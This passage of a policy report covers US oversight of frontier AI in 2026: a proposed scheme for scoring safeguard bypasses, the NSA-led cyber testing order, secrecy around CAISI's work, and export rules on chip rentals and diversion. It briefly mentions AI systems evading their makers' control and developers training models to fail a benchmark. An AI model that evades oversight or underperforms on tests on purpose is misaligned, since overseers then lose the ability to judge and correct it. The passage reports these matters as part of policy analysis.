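The new classifier also blocks more innocent requests during ordinary programming and debugging. Much of this burden falls on people who defend computer systems, since their work looks a lot like an attacker's. Commerce could not have weighed this harm against the benefit without knowing how often the classifier blocks innocent requests and how often it misses harmful ones.

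There was also no agreed measure of how serious a bypass has to be before the government should act. For chips, BIS can compare a number on a data sheet with a published limit. Anthropic has proposed scoring a bypass on four points, and it is drafting the scheme with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other companies:

| Criterion | What would raise the score |
|---|---|
| Capability gain | The bypass gives users much more than existing tools and weaker models do |
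| Breadth | The same method works for many kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | It works on the first or second try, with little skill |
| Discoverability | The method is already public or easy to find |

Based on Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's finding would score low on the first two points. It might score higher on discoverability because it reached the government within three days of the release, although Amazon's researchers are not typical users. Developers would have an incentive to score their own models low, so the scheme would be more useful to BIS if CAISI did the scoring.

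### OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and the threat of another letter

On June 26, the day Lutnick partly reopened Mythos 5, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a short list of government-approved partners, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. OpenAI had shown officials what the model could do before releasing it. The company said the government had asked for the limited release and that it had told the government which partners were taking part. OpenAI called the arrangement a "short-term step" toward wider availability. Axios reported that the company considered such reviews unsustainable.

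On the same day, OpenAI and Anthropic each ended up with a powerful model that only approved organizations could use. An export control had restricted Anthropic's model, while OpenAI had agreed to a request. The request was much less disruptive because OpenAI's model had no existing customers to cut off, and it raised none of the questions about exports. But OpenAI knew what had happened to Anthropic two weeks earlier, so it is hard to say how freely it agreed.

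Representative Ami Bera asked Kessler whether the government could make the next developer cooperate, given that Executive Order 14409, signed ten days before the letter to Anthropic, had made testing voluntary. Kessler answered that developers now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" to restrict a model's spread if they did not follow the order's voluntary testing process, S&P Global reported. He had earlier avoided saying that BIS had analyzed the model itself.

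Members of both parties questioned BIS's methods. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected that the government was making major policy through private letters to single companies instead of rules that apply to everyone. Keith Self, a Republican, asked whether Congress should examine the bureau's policies before paying for more enforcement. Kessler told Self he did not think more regulation meant more national security. But according to *Export limits on Anthropic LLMs a step toward industry standards* (Swift, 2026), he also expected the government to write more rules for releasing frontier models, and he described the restrictions on Anthropic as a step toward objective standards for reviewing them.

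Anthropic also wants the government to be able to block an unsafe model, but under a statute with a transparent process and a technical basis. On June 30 it promised to give government evaluators earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, lend them technical staff and computing power, and tell them quickly about serious bypasses. These promises would give CAISI more information and resources before the next release, but they don't require BIS to consult CAISI before sending another letter.

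## The June 2026 executive order: the lead on testing moves to the National Security Agency

On June 2, 2026, ten days before Lutnick's letter to Anthropic, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409. It set up voluntary government testing of AI models that are unusually good at hacking and gave the deciding role to the National Security Agency (NSA). The NSA is the part of the Defense Department that intercepts foreign communications, breaks into foreign computer networks and helps protect American ones. Under the Commerce Department's 2025 instructions, CAISI was to lead evaluations of AI systems and coordinate with the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies. The order roughly reversed that relationship for cyber capabilities.

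The administration had argued about AI testing for at least a month. In early May it was considering a plan for the Pentagon to test the models that federal, state and local governments use, according to Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026). Lawfare's *The AI Regulation Knife Fight* describes a proposal by the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, for an evaluation center under the Director of National Intelligence. A later draft order gave the NSA, the Treasury and other agencies 90 days to test new models. CyberScoop (2026) reported that Trump postponed that order hours before its planned announcement. The version he signed allows up to 30 days.

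### The procedure

Section 3 of the White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to design the tests and a framework for using them. CISA helps civilian agencies and companies defend their systems.

A developer that takes part starts by asking the government whether a model still in development is a "covered frontier model". The government measures the model's hacking ability with a classified benchmark. If the result passes a classified threshold, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before anyone else outside the company gets the model. The developer and the government also choose "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure, which get the model next and can use it to strengthen their defenses. Public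 release comes last, and the order sets no timetable for it.

The government's access can begin up to 30 days before the release to partners. If a developer plans to give a model to a group of banks and power companies on October 1 and to the public on November 1, the government's access could begin on September 1, two months before the public release. A developer that offered the model for only two days would also be taking part.

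The order leaves "such a determination" to the NSA director, but the grammar doesn't make clear whether that means setting the threshold, deciding that a particular model has passed it, or both. Before making the determination, the director has to consult the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA, but doesn't have to consult NIST. NIST's formal role comes earlier, when the three agencies have to consult its director about the benchmark and the framework.

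| Task | Who is responsible | Who must be consulted | Due in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classified benchmark and threshold | Treasury, NSA and CISA, with the determination left to the NSA director | NIST and White House officials | August 1 |
| Voluntary framework for developers | Treasury, NSA and CISA | NIST and White House officials | August 1 |
| Clearinghouse for software flaws | Treasury | NSA, CISA and the national cyber director | July 2 |
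| Directives to defend civilian federal systems, and help for states and critical infrastructure | CISA | White House officials | July 2 |

The Treasury's clearinghouse is supposed to coordinate the search for software flaws, verify them and get patches to the people who need them. CISA's tasks include helping rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain defensive tools, in some cases the covered models. The order provides no new money for this work. The Congressional Research Service noted that the Treasury had not specifically requested funds for the clearinghouse in its 2027 budget.

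CISA was also poorly equipped to share the lead. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute in New York, reports that the Trump administration had cut the agency's staff by a third and forced out nearly all its senior career officials. The Treasury has more expertise in banking than in hacking, so the NSA would probably have had the most influence over the benchmark even if the order had not given the NSA's director the final decision.

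### What the order says about licensing

Nothing in section 3 may be read as authorizing a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This clause limits only what section 3 authorizes, so it does not guarantee that developers can release a model without permission. Section 5 preserves the powers agencies have under other laws, including BIS's power over exports under ECRA, and gives developers no right to enforce the order in court.

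Commerce could therefore require an export license for Anthropic's models ten days later without contradicting the order's text. That action may still affect other developers, because a company deciding whether to join a voluntary program would want to know what the government does to companies that decline. The Congressional Research Service suggested that Congress examine how the action against Anthropic affects compliance with the order.

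The program also has gaps if developers really are free to refuse. The order sets no penalty for staying out, and the Chinese company Moonshot has little reason to send its next model to a US intelligence agency. The NSA could test a Chinese open-weight model after its release, but a designation would come too late to give anyone early access.

### The limits on CAISI's reports

CAISI began to lose its public role before Trump signed the order. On May 11, Courtney Rozen of Reuters reported that the Commerce Department had removed its six-day-old announcement of the testing agreements with Google, xAI and Microsoft. The link led to an error message and later to CAISI's website. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* says the department gave no explanation.

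On June 9, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies carried out the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarizes the story, which relied on unnamed sources. Cairncross was among the officials behind the directive, and the *Journal* described the order as a win for him and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Some officials objected that the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. CAISI was expected to keep testing models and working with other agencies, so the directive mainly affected what outsiders could learn.

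The directive reportedly followed growing concern that advanced models could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. That concern is a good reason to withhold a working jailbreak or the details of an attack, but a weaker reason to withhold a score, especially for an open-weight model that others can test themselves.

Members of both parties objected. Senator Ted Budd (2026), a North Carolina Republican, wrote to Cairncross and Kratsios on June 26. He praised the NSA's "world-class cybersecurity expertise" and supported its role, but asked that CAISI keep working alongside it and publish its research where possible. He argued that by publishing its findings, CAISI had helped other researchers and warned American businesses about security flaws in DeepSeek's models.

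CAISI's assessments of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 still came out in July, so the halt was not total. But in August Representative Ro Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, complained that CAISI had stopped publishing results on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, research that the administration's AI Action Plan had asked for. If the pause was meant to last only while agencies carried out the order, August 1 was the obvious time to end it, but by November CAISI had stopped publishing its research.

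The center also had few leaders who could have resisted the change. The White House removed its new director, Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he started in April. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over temporarily.

### A framework that outsiders can't read

The agencies finished the voluntary framework roughly on time, according to *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (CBS News, 2026). *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported on August 3 that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. Unlike the benchmark, the framework is not classified, but the White House would not disclose its contents or say when companies would start using it.

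Later that month the NSA's deputy director declined to say which companies were taking part, although the agency wanted access to "all" AI models, according to DiMolfetta's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026). CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the framework was still unpublished on September 10.

By then the nonprofit Protect Democracy had sued to obtain it. *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (Hale, 2026) described the group's fear that secrecy could hide manipulation and corruption. The complaint called the arrangement a "secret de facto regulatory regime", according to Law360's *Watchdog Sues To Unmask Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review*. The two sides reached an agreement in September, but Cairncross's office later declined to produce key documents, as The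 Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported in the autumn.

Secrecy is easier to defend for the benchmark than for the framework. Developers who knew the benchmark's tasks could train their models on them, or train them to fail. Enemies might also learn which attacks the NSA worries about most. The framework should cover more ordinary matters, such as how to apply, who may handle a developer's model and what the government may use it for. While it is secret, a developer outside the three companies that saw the draft can't easily decide whether its terms are acceptable, and a hospital can't find out how to become a trusted partner.

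### The Super Intelligence Force and the safety pact

In September, after alarming reports of AI systems evading their makers' control, Trump asked leading developers to police themselves under a voluntary safety pact. By early November, the administration had not said how it would monitor the developers, ABC News reported. On October 4, days after meeting the companies' leaders, Trump announced a new body, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026). That month he also named Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, as his "AI czar" to coordinate federal efforts to keep the United States ahead in AI.

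None of this changed the Commerce Department's legal powers. The pact gave NIST no new way to make a company submit a model. Because no monitoring arrangements have been published, it is hard to say whether Commerce has any part in it.

The larger change for Commerce was reported on October 12, when Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a story in The Information that three senior officials from its testing center, by then called CAISSI, would move to the White House and report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official blamed coordination problems with Commerce and said the center's leaders needed to be closer to where the White House made AI decisions. A senior Commerce official said Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross six months earlier to help manage the center. If so, he began sharing control of it before the June executive order.

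The move might get the center's findings to people who can act on them. But Lutnick would keep the power to restrict a model, while senior people who could tell him whether the restriction made sense would work for someone else.

### The case for the NSA

The NSA has information that CAISI lacks about how foreign governments break into American networks and about unpublished software flaws. It can therefore test whether a model could find a flaw that matters to an actual adversary, which is more useful than testing whether the model can solve a public hacking exercise. A classified benchmark is also less likely to end up in a model's training data.

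Experience of real attacks also matters. CAISI and its British counterpart tested Kimi K3 on a simulated network that nobody was defending. People who break into well-defended networks for a living should be able to design a more realistic test and judge whether a model's partial success is worrying.

These are strong reasons for the NSA to take part, but weaker ones for it to have the final say. CAISI's May 2026 agreements already allowed testing in classified settings. The NSA could have supplied secret tasks and specialists while CAISI ran the program and published what it safely could, which is close to what Budd asked for.

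### The case against

The NSA helps write the test and decides which models pass it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that giving one agency both roles weakens the framework's credibility because no qualified outsider can catch mistakes.

Mistakes are likely near the threshold even if everyone is competent. Say the benchmark has 100 independent tasks, a model has to solve 50 to be covered, and a particular model has a 55% chance of solving each one. The model will solve 55 on average, but the standard deviation is

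√(100 × 0.55 × 0.45) ≈ 5 tasks

so in about 13% of runs it will solve fewer than 50 and escape the designation. An outside assessor could ask how many times the NSA ran the test, or whether it gave the model enough time. A developer that knows neither the score nor the threshold can't ask very good questions.

*Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), by the law firm Ropes & Gray, points out that developers may not know in advance whether a model will be covered. It adds that the public gets no chance to comment on the criteria, though it normally does with federal standards.

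The order also covers only cyber risk. A specialized biology model that helps people design dangerous viruses might be useless at hacking, so it would never become a covered frontier model. CAISI can still test such a model if the developer agrees. But there is no designation for biological or chemical risk, and no 30-day window tied to one. A general-purpose model that falls just short of the cyber threshold could therefore be released immediately, even if it posed a serious biological risk.

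The NSA also has a conflict of interest. On June 5, three days after the order, Trump signed a memorandum telling national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models widely available to their staff, so the NSA is likely to use the models it tests. If a model finds hundreds of unknown flaws in foreign software, a spy agency benefits most before anyone fixes them, while the banks and hospitals that run the same software want the fixes immediately. The order requires rules on how the government may use the models it receives. Those rules could settle much of this concern, but they are part of the unpublished framework.

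Foreign developers have a further reason not to take part. Ropes & Gray warns that sending a model to an American intelligence agency may raise security concerns in a developer's home country. A French company might be willing to work with a civilian agency like NIST but not to give its model to the NSA. Even American companies have to consider the risk of theft, because a government collection of sensitive model details would be an attractive target. Merve Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, accepts that few people would object to the order's cyber defense plans on their own. Most of the criticism concerns who does the testing and who can check it.

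### Outside assessors and a role for NIST

The Federation of American Scientists proposes putting an assessor between the developer and the NSA. The Defense Department would choose the assessor from its federally funded research and development centers, nonprofit organizations that work almost entirely for the government. Candidates include MITRE's national security center, the Institute for Defense Analyses, MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. They already have secure buildings, technical staff and experience with the agencies named in the order.

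As in FedRAMP's process for cloud services, an assessor would examine the model and report its findings, and the government would make the final decision. Because their contracts restrict outside work, the centers don't depend on money from AI developers and have no financial stake in whether a model counts as covered. The federation acknowledges that the extra step would take time and money.

This would solve only part of the problem. The assessors would be independent of the developers, but the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, would choose and pay them. A laboratory that depends on Defense Department contracts may hesitate to report that the NSA set the threshold badly. Still, a second group of experts would have access to the classified evidence, which is more than the order provides.

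Under the second half of the proposal, NIST would consult the NSA and CISA and publish criteria for trusted partners, which would vary with an organization's function. The job suits NIST because it has long experience of turning security needs into requirements that outsiders can check, and the criteria would not reveal how the classified benchmark works. A regional power company could see what it needed to qualify, and a rejected company could compare itself with those accepted. At present, nobody outside the process can tell whether an early user was chosen for its national importance or its connections.

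### Proposals to make testing mandatory

Congress could settle several of these questions by law. Commerce created CAISI without a statute, which made it easier for the White House to remove its director, stop its reports and take over its staff. Transformer argues that the American system for vetting models has little influence over what happens. Days before the halt on CAISI's reports became public, OpenAI had called for a stronger CAISI.

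The Congressional Research Service lists two proposals. The Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025 would require evaluations of certain AI models before deployment. A discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026 is closer to the executive order's subject and would create frameworks for transparency, assessment and security testing of frontier models. The Service also describes Congress's basic choice as whether to keep relying on voluntary cooperation or require tests of some models before their release.

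Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). He proposed a law that would mandate risk assessments for frontier developers, provide for outside testing and evaluators inside the laboratories, and let the government block risky training. He opposes a general pause but would make a developer wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

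Amodei's plan would let the government intervene earlier than the order or an export control would. The NSA's 30 days begin when a model is nearly ready for its first outside users, and BIS acted against Anthropic after the public had access to the company's model. To block a training run, experts would have to judge a model that doesn't exist yet. That is harder than testing a finished model and would probably require the resident evaluators Amodei wants.

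David Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that large companies would use regulation to protect themselves from competition. Anthropic could afford the required tests more easily than a start-up could, but a law limited to frontier developers would spare most start-ups. Whether the law protected the largest companies would depend on where Congress set the threshold and who was allowed to see it.

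## Remote access and diversion: the November 2026 rule

A Chinese company that can't import the best American chips can still rent them in a data center abroad, for example in Malaysia or Singapore. It sends its data over the internet and gets back a trained model. Such rentals were usually legal until November 2026. Smuggling the chips on to China was a crime, but BIS had trouble detecting it. A rule that took effect on November 19 was meant to make both renting and smuggling harder.

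### Renting chips abroad

Chinese companies soon looked for ways around the chip controls of October 2022. CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update* describes how iFlyTek, a speech recognition company on the Entity List, rented access to Nvidia's A100 chips through third parties. BIS had little power to object because of its 2009 and 2014 advisory opinions on online computing. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a law firm's alert, concludes that foreign data centers could lawfully serve customers in places where exporting the chips would have required a license. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* calls this the perceived "cloud loophole".

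Advanced chips already needed a license if the buyer or its ultimate parent was headquartered in Country Group D:5 or Macau, even if the buyer was located elsewhere. BIS issued guidance on foreign subsidiaries on May 31, 2026. The Malaysian subsidiary of a Shenzhen company, for example, couldn't buy a rack of H100s without a license, but it could rent one from a nearby data center.

### The Megaspeed investigation and the Nvidia scandal

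The rule followed a scandal over Megaspeed International, a Singapore company that rents computing power to Chinese customers from data centers in Southeast Asia. US authorities suspect it of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Megaspeed says it runs a "legitimate and lawful business" and has hired outside lawyers to investigate.

Megaspeed's ownership is hard to follow. The company began as the overseas arm of a Chinese video game developer. In March 2023 all its shares passed to Huang Le Limited, a British Virgin Islands company that bears the Chinese name of the businesswoman Alice Huang, according to ABC News' *Megaspeed says Alice Huang left in 2025, company conducts probe* (2026). By November 2023 she was no longer listed as a director, and an entity owned by a Singaporean, Tan Yong Pong, held her shares. Yet Singapore's government, which began investigating in February 2025, identified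 her as the chief executive at the time and one of the company's key controllers. Megaspeed says she left in August 2025. In May 2026 the short seller Culper Research, which makes money when share prices fall, quoted an employee calling her "actually still our boss".

The Commerce Department opened its own investigation in 2024, as Megaspeed's total assets grew about 90-fold in a year, to almost $3 billion. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of its sales to the company. The next month Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, and Commerce agents inspected Megaspeed's sites with Singaporean officers and interviewed Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took over the criminal case. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) attributes this chronology to a joint statement by the two departments. Singapore's authorities withheld Huang's passport for a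 time. They suspected she had played down her role, but found too little evidence of a crime.

In October 2026 *The New York Times* reported that Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had a close relationship with Alice Huang, who is not related to him, and that US intelligence agencies had determined she was passing information to Beijing. The FBI was investigating, according to Associated Press' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns after his affair raises national security concerns* (2026). Nvidia said it had "no reason to believe" that the relationship had compromised national security or its secrets. Jensen Huang resigned on November 12 and returned 11 days later. On the day he resigned, Attorney General Todd Blanche said the Justice Department had not concluded whether Alice Huang was a spy. China rejected the allegation.

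The important question for export control is how much Nvidia knew about where its chips were going. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) cites reports that Alice Huang helped broker $12 billion in deals between Nvidia and Megaspeed. Jensen Huang told the Senate Banking Committee under oath that diversion was hard for Nvidia to control because it probably happened at its "customer's customer's customer".

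On December 8, after the rule had taken effect, prosecutors in New York announced charges against Shuwei "Sam" Shao, a Chinese executive; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang; and Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a cofounder of the American server maker Super Micro (U.S. Department of Justice, *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology*, 2026). Prosecutors allege that Shao financed the purchase of Nvidia servers for Megaspeed and its customers, some with ties to the Chinese military, and coordinated their shipment to China. Oreskovic writes in *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed* (2026) that this appears to be the first time US law enforcement has officially linked Megaspeed to chip smuggling. The charges do not accuse Nvidia or Jensen Huang of direct involvement.

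The alleged scheme involved about $2.5 billion worth of servers. If a server with eight chips costs $300,000, that is roughly 67,000 chips. The defendants allegedly kept non-working replicas to show to US inspectors after the real servers had left for China, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *CEO linked to Megaspeed charged with conspiring to divert Nvidia chips* (2026). If prosecutors can prove this, an inspector who visits the right building and counts the right number of machines can still miss a diversion.

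### The control on data centers

Under the new rule's end-use control, a supplier needs a license to export, reexport or transfer advanced AI chips, or servers containing them, if it knows they will go into a data center that provides a "significant" amount of computing power to companies headquartered in Country Group D:5 or Macau. Companies with an ultimate parent there count too. The control applies wherever the data center is located, in Germany as well as in Malaysia. Under the EAR, "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability, so a supplier can't escape the control by avoiding an obvious question.

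BIS will review these applications case by case, which makes the newest chips easier to rent than to buy. A Shenzhen company that wants to import Nvidia's B200 faces a presumption of denial, but a data center that wants to rent B200s to the same company doesn't.

"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 TPP in total. For the H100, with a TPP of 15,824,

12,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 758

so a data center can provide about 760 H100s before the control applies. The same limit allows only 333 B200s. At 40% of their peak speed, 758 H100s would need more than ten years for a training run of 10^26 operations, so nobody will train a frontier model of that size below the threshold. Smaller models are another matter. DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model took 2.788 million hours on H800 chips, which do arithmetic about as fast as H100s:

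2,788,000 ÷ 758 ≈ 3,680 hours, or about 153 days

A Chinese company could therefore stay below the limit and train a model like V3 in five months.

To keep operators from avoiding the threshold by dividing a customer's chips among several buildings, BIS counts "linked data centers" together. These are sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators with several sites assess whether BIS would count them together and consider whether to keep the machines that serve Chinese customers separate.

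The control also applies after a sale. If a data center operator bought its chips for local customers and later provides more than the threshold to a Chinese company, it needs a license even if it had no part in the original export. The *de minimis* exception, which exempts some foreign products that contain only a small share of controlled US parts, doesn't apply, so a foreign server maker can't avoid the control by building an American chip into a larger machine.

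BIS exempted "commercial recommender systems", which choose what to show people in an online shop or on social media, because it reasoned that they don't pose the same threat to national security. The exemption spares a lot of ordinary business, since Chinese shopping and video companies have customers all over the world. However, a company can use the same chips to recommend videos and train a language model at different times of the day.

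Data centers that were already above the threshold when BIS published the rule have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license if they want to continue the service. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions". BIS can take 90 days or longer to decide an ordinary application, so an operator that applied on the first day could still be waiting at the deadline. Goods already on their way when the rule took effect got a separate 30-day grace period, with conditions.

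### Five countries and the chip foundries

BIS used a simpler method for diversion. It now requires a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the customer is, because it considers the risk of diversion there higher than normal. The Secretary of Commerce can add countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the supplier reports the transaction.

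BIS also warned governments that it will watch for countries that "tolerate evasion" and may respond with import restrictions, more licensing or a lower status in the export control system. Malaysia therefore has a reason to inspect data centers itself, although BIS has no authority over Malaysian inspectors.

Another part of the rule deals with chips that Chinese companies design themselves and have made abroad. A foundry, a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs, can't always tell whether a design is for a phone or an AI data center. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) therefore told foundries to presume that an advanced logic chip was a controlled data center chip unless they could show otherwise. One way to do so was to confirm that the finished chip had fewer than 30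 billion transistors. (The H100 has 80 billion.)

The November rule removes some of these ways to avoid needing a license. It affects foundries and packaging companies when BIS has not approved or authorized the chip's designer. Whether it applies depends on where the designer or its ultimate parent is based. BIS presumably worried that a designer could set up in a country with weaker controls, or misdescribe a chip. An honest designer of phone chips in an affected country may now need a license for a product unrelated to AI.

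### Why BIS controlled the chip's use

When Commerce restricted Anthropic's models in June, it had to argue that letting someone use a model over the internet was an export. The November rule mostly avoids that argument. Shipping an H100 to Malaysia is clearly an export, so BIS can attach conditions to it. As under any end-use control, the license depends on what the chip will be used for after it arrives, so BIS doesn't have to treat a login from Shenzhen as an export.

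The advisory opinions can therefore stay in force, although Wiley finds that the rule "materially narrows" their scope. BIS also didn't have to wait for the Remote Access Security Act, whose Senate version has two Republican and two Democratic sponsors, according to Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*.

The argument is weaker when the chips are already abroad and nobody ships anything. BIS can rely on the EAR's definition of a "transfer (in-country)" as a change in an item's end use or end user within one foreign country. If an operator in Malaysia takes on a large Chinese customer, BIS can call that a new end use. The operator could answer that it bought the chips to rent them out and is still doing so. A court would then have to decide whether a new customer is a new use. That dispute seems easier for the government to win than one over whether a login is an export.

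For a service that was running before November 19, even the customer is the same. This may explain why BIS threatened those data centers with "future export restrictions" instead of calling the service a violation. Operators will need new chips whatever the legal status of their old ones, so such restrictions would still affect them.

Controlling the chip also leaves a gap, because it works only for chips that have left the United States:

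| Transaction | License needed under the November rule? |
|---|---|
| A supplier ships H100s to a Malaysian-owned operator in Malaysia | Yes, because of the destination |
| It ships them to an American-owned operator in Malaysia with no Chinese customers | No, but the supplier must report it |
| The American-owned operator will rent 1,000 of them to a Shenzhen company | Yes, because of the end use |
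| A German operator in Germany will rent 1,000 to the Shenzhen company | Yes, because of the end use |
| The German operator will rent out only 700 | No |
| An operator in Virginia rents 1,000 to the Shenzhen company | No, because the chips are not exported |

The last case is odd because the Shenzhen company gets the same computing power. BIS's 2024 proposal on identifying cloud customers would at least have given the government information about some of them, but BIS never finalized it.

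### An operator near the threshold

Consider a Malaysian-owned operator in Johor, across the strait from Singapore, that bought 3,000 H100s in 2025. It rents 700 of them to a game company headquartered in Shenzhen:

700 × 15,824 = 11,076,800

That is 92% of the threshold, so the operator can carry on without a license. If the game company asks for another 100 H100s, the total rises to 12,659,200 and the operator must get a license before agreeing. The operator would also need a license if the company replaced its 700 H100s with 350 B200s, because half as many chips would have a combined TPP of 12,600,000. A sales manager who counts chips, as most people in the business do, could miss the license requirement.

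Suppose the operator instead offers 100 H100s at its other site, near Kuala Lumpur. If the two sites share work and data as one system, BIS counts them together and the operator needs a license. If the sites are separate, the operator probably doesn't need one.

A second Chinese customer makes the count less certain. If a Beijing company rents 200 H100s, neither customer exceeds the threshold alone, but together they have 900 chips and a TPP of 14,241,600. In its explanation of the rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) refers to computing power for "an entity" in one place and for "companies" in another. Morrison Foerster calls the way BIS adds up computing power a key issue for comments, which are due by January 19, 2027. Until then, a careful operator would count all its Chinese customers together.

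TPP also measures speed, so the length of the rental doesn't seem to matter. A customer who rents 700 H100s for a year gets 255,500 chip-days and stays below the threshold, while one who rents 800 for a day gets only 800 and exceeds it. A limit on total operations would fit the purpose better, but the operator would have to keep a running count for each customer.

If the game company wants the chips only to recommend games to players, the operator can rely on the exemption, but it should ask for more than the company's promise. If the operator wants to buy new chips for any customer, its supplier now needs a license because the chips are going to Malaysia, and BIS will probably ask about the Shenzhen customer when the supplier applies.

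### What BIS would have to see

To enforce the rule, BIS has to know whether the chips are where they should be, who is using them, how much, and for what. A method for finding out one of these things can be useless for the others.

The usual way to find missing chips is to visit and count them. The alleged dummy servers show the weakness of counting, but a replica that passes for a server on a shelf can't do any calculations. If one server in ten is a dummy and an inspector picks 30 at random and switches them on, the chance of finding at least one dummy is

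1 − 0.9^30 ≈ 0.96, or 96%

This test is inexpensive, but it fails if the operator chooses which servers are tested or refuses access to some of them. According to Oreskovic, Huang said that Nvidia had blacklisted Megaspeed because the company wouldn't open some boxes. Megaspeed has since hired an American law firm to carry out a "comprehensive census" of its chips, which will be more convincing if the lawyers bring someone who can turn on the machines.

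BIS could also check chips' locations remotely, using the timing method it suggested in the AI Diffusion Rule. Each chip would reply using a secret key stored inside it, so that no other machine could reply in its place. A chip in Johor could reply to a server in Singapore within about 2 milliseconds, while one in Hainan, the nearest Chinese province at about 2,000 kilometers away, would take at least 20. That gap is wide enough that ordinary network delays wouldn't matter much. A chip that doesn't reply may be in China, switched off or behind a firewall, so BIS would still need inspectors to follow up. ABC News reports that one proposal in the Senate would ask Commerce to track AI chips.

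Location checks don't help with remote access. If the game company rents 2,000 H100s in Johor, the checks will correctly show that all of them are in Johor.

To do that, BIS has to find out who the customer is, and it has given much of the work to data centers, foundries and exporters. They must investigate their customers, including direct and indirect ownership by people in Country Group D:5 or Macau. Megaspeed's history suggests how hard this can be. Its share register pointed to a Singaporean owner, but an employee and Singapore's government pointed to Alice Huang. An operator's compliance officer usually has the register and a questionnaire, but lacks government powers such as withholding a passport.

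The amount of computing power is easier to establish because operators bill for it, but each operator knows only how much a customer rents from it. A company that rents 700 H100s from each of five unrelated operators has 3,500, and none of the five has to apply for a license. Training one model across five separate sites would be difficult, but the company could run five experiments at once or serve a finished model to the public. BIS could discover the total only by collecting information from operators below the threshold.

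The hardest question is what the customer is doing. Training a large language model usually keeps many chips working in step for weeks, with heavy traffic between them. A recommender that serves shoppers handles many small requests, more of them in the evening. An operator could look for these patterns without reading the customer's data. However, recommenders also have to be trained, and modern ones can be large neural networks, so the patterns overlap. BIS would benefit from a tested method for telling the two workloads apart, with a known error rate. NIST develops methods of that kind, but BIS doesn't mention NIST in the rule's summary or the press release. BIS also has few people to read such evidence and visit data centers in five more countries.

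### A rule that other departments wrote

BIS announced that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, the president's staff for coordinating security policy. Departments often help draft one another's rules, but they rarely announce that they didn't write their own. The rule's legal authority still comes from ECRA, BIS still has to answer the comments and grant the licenses, and any company that sues would have to challenge it as a Commerce Department rule.

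In the week before the announcement, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said publicly that Commerce had been late to restrict Nvidia's exports to Megaspeed. President Trump acknowledged the dispute, said he understood both sides, and suggested that Lutnick might have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China. Commerce and Justice responded with the joint statement that dated the Megaspeed investigation to 2024.

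The press release may therefore mean that Commerce was distancing itself from a rule it didn't want, or that the Treasury insisted on the credit. Neither reading fits perfectly with The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule*, which reported before the announcement that Commerce itself was finishing the rule and might use it to answer its critics. Commerce had probably done much of the technical work before the Treasury and the National Security Council took control of the final text, but the public record doesn't show who wrote which part.

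The Treasury has relevant expertise from administering financial sanctions. It has spent decades tracing owners who hide behind shell companies, which is the problem Megaspeed presents. It knows less about how data centers share work or how a recommender differs from a chatbot. The rule's technical contact is still a BIS official, who may have to ask the Treasury what it intended if an operator asks him how to count two Chinese customers.

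### Objections from companies

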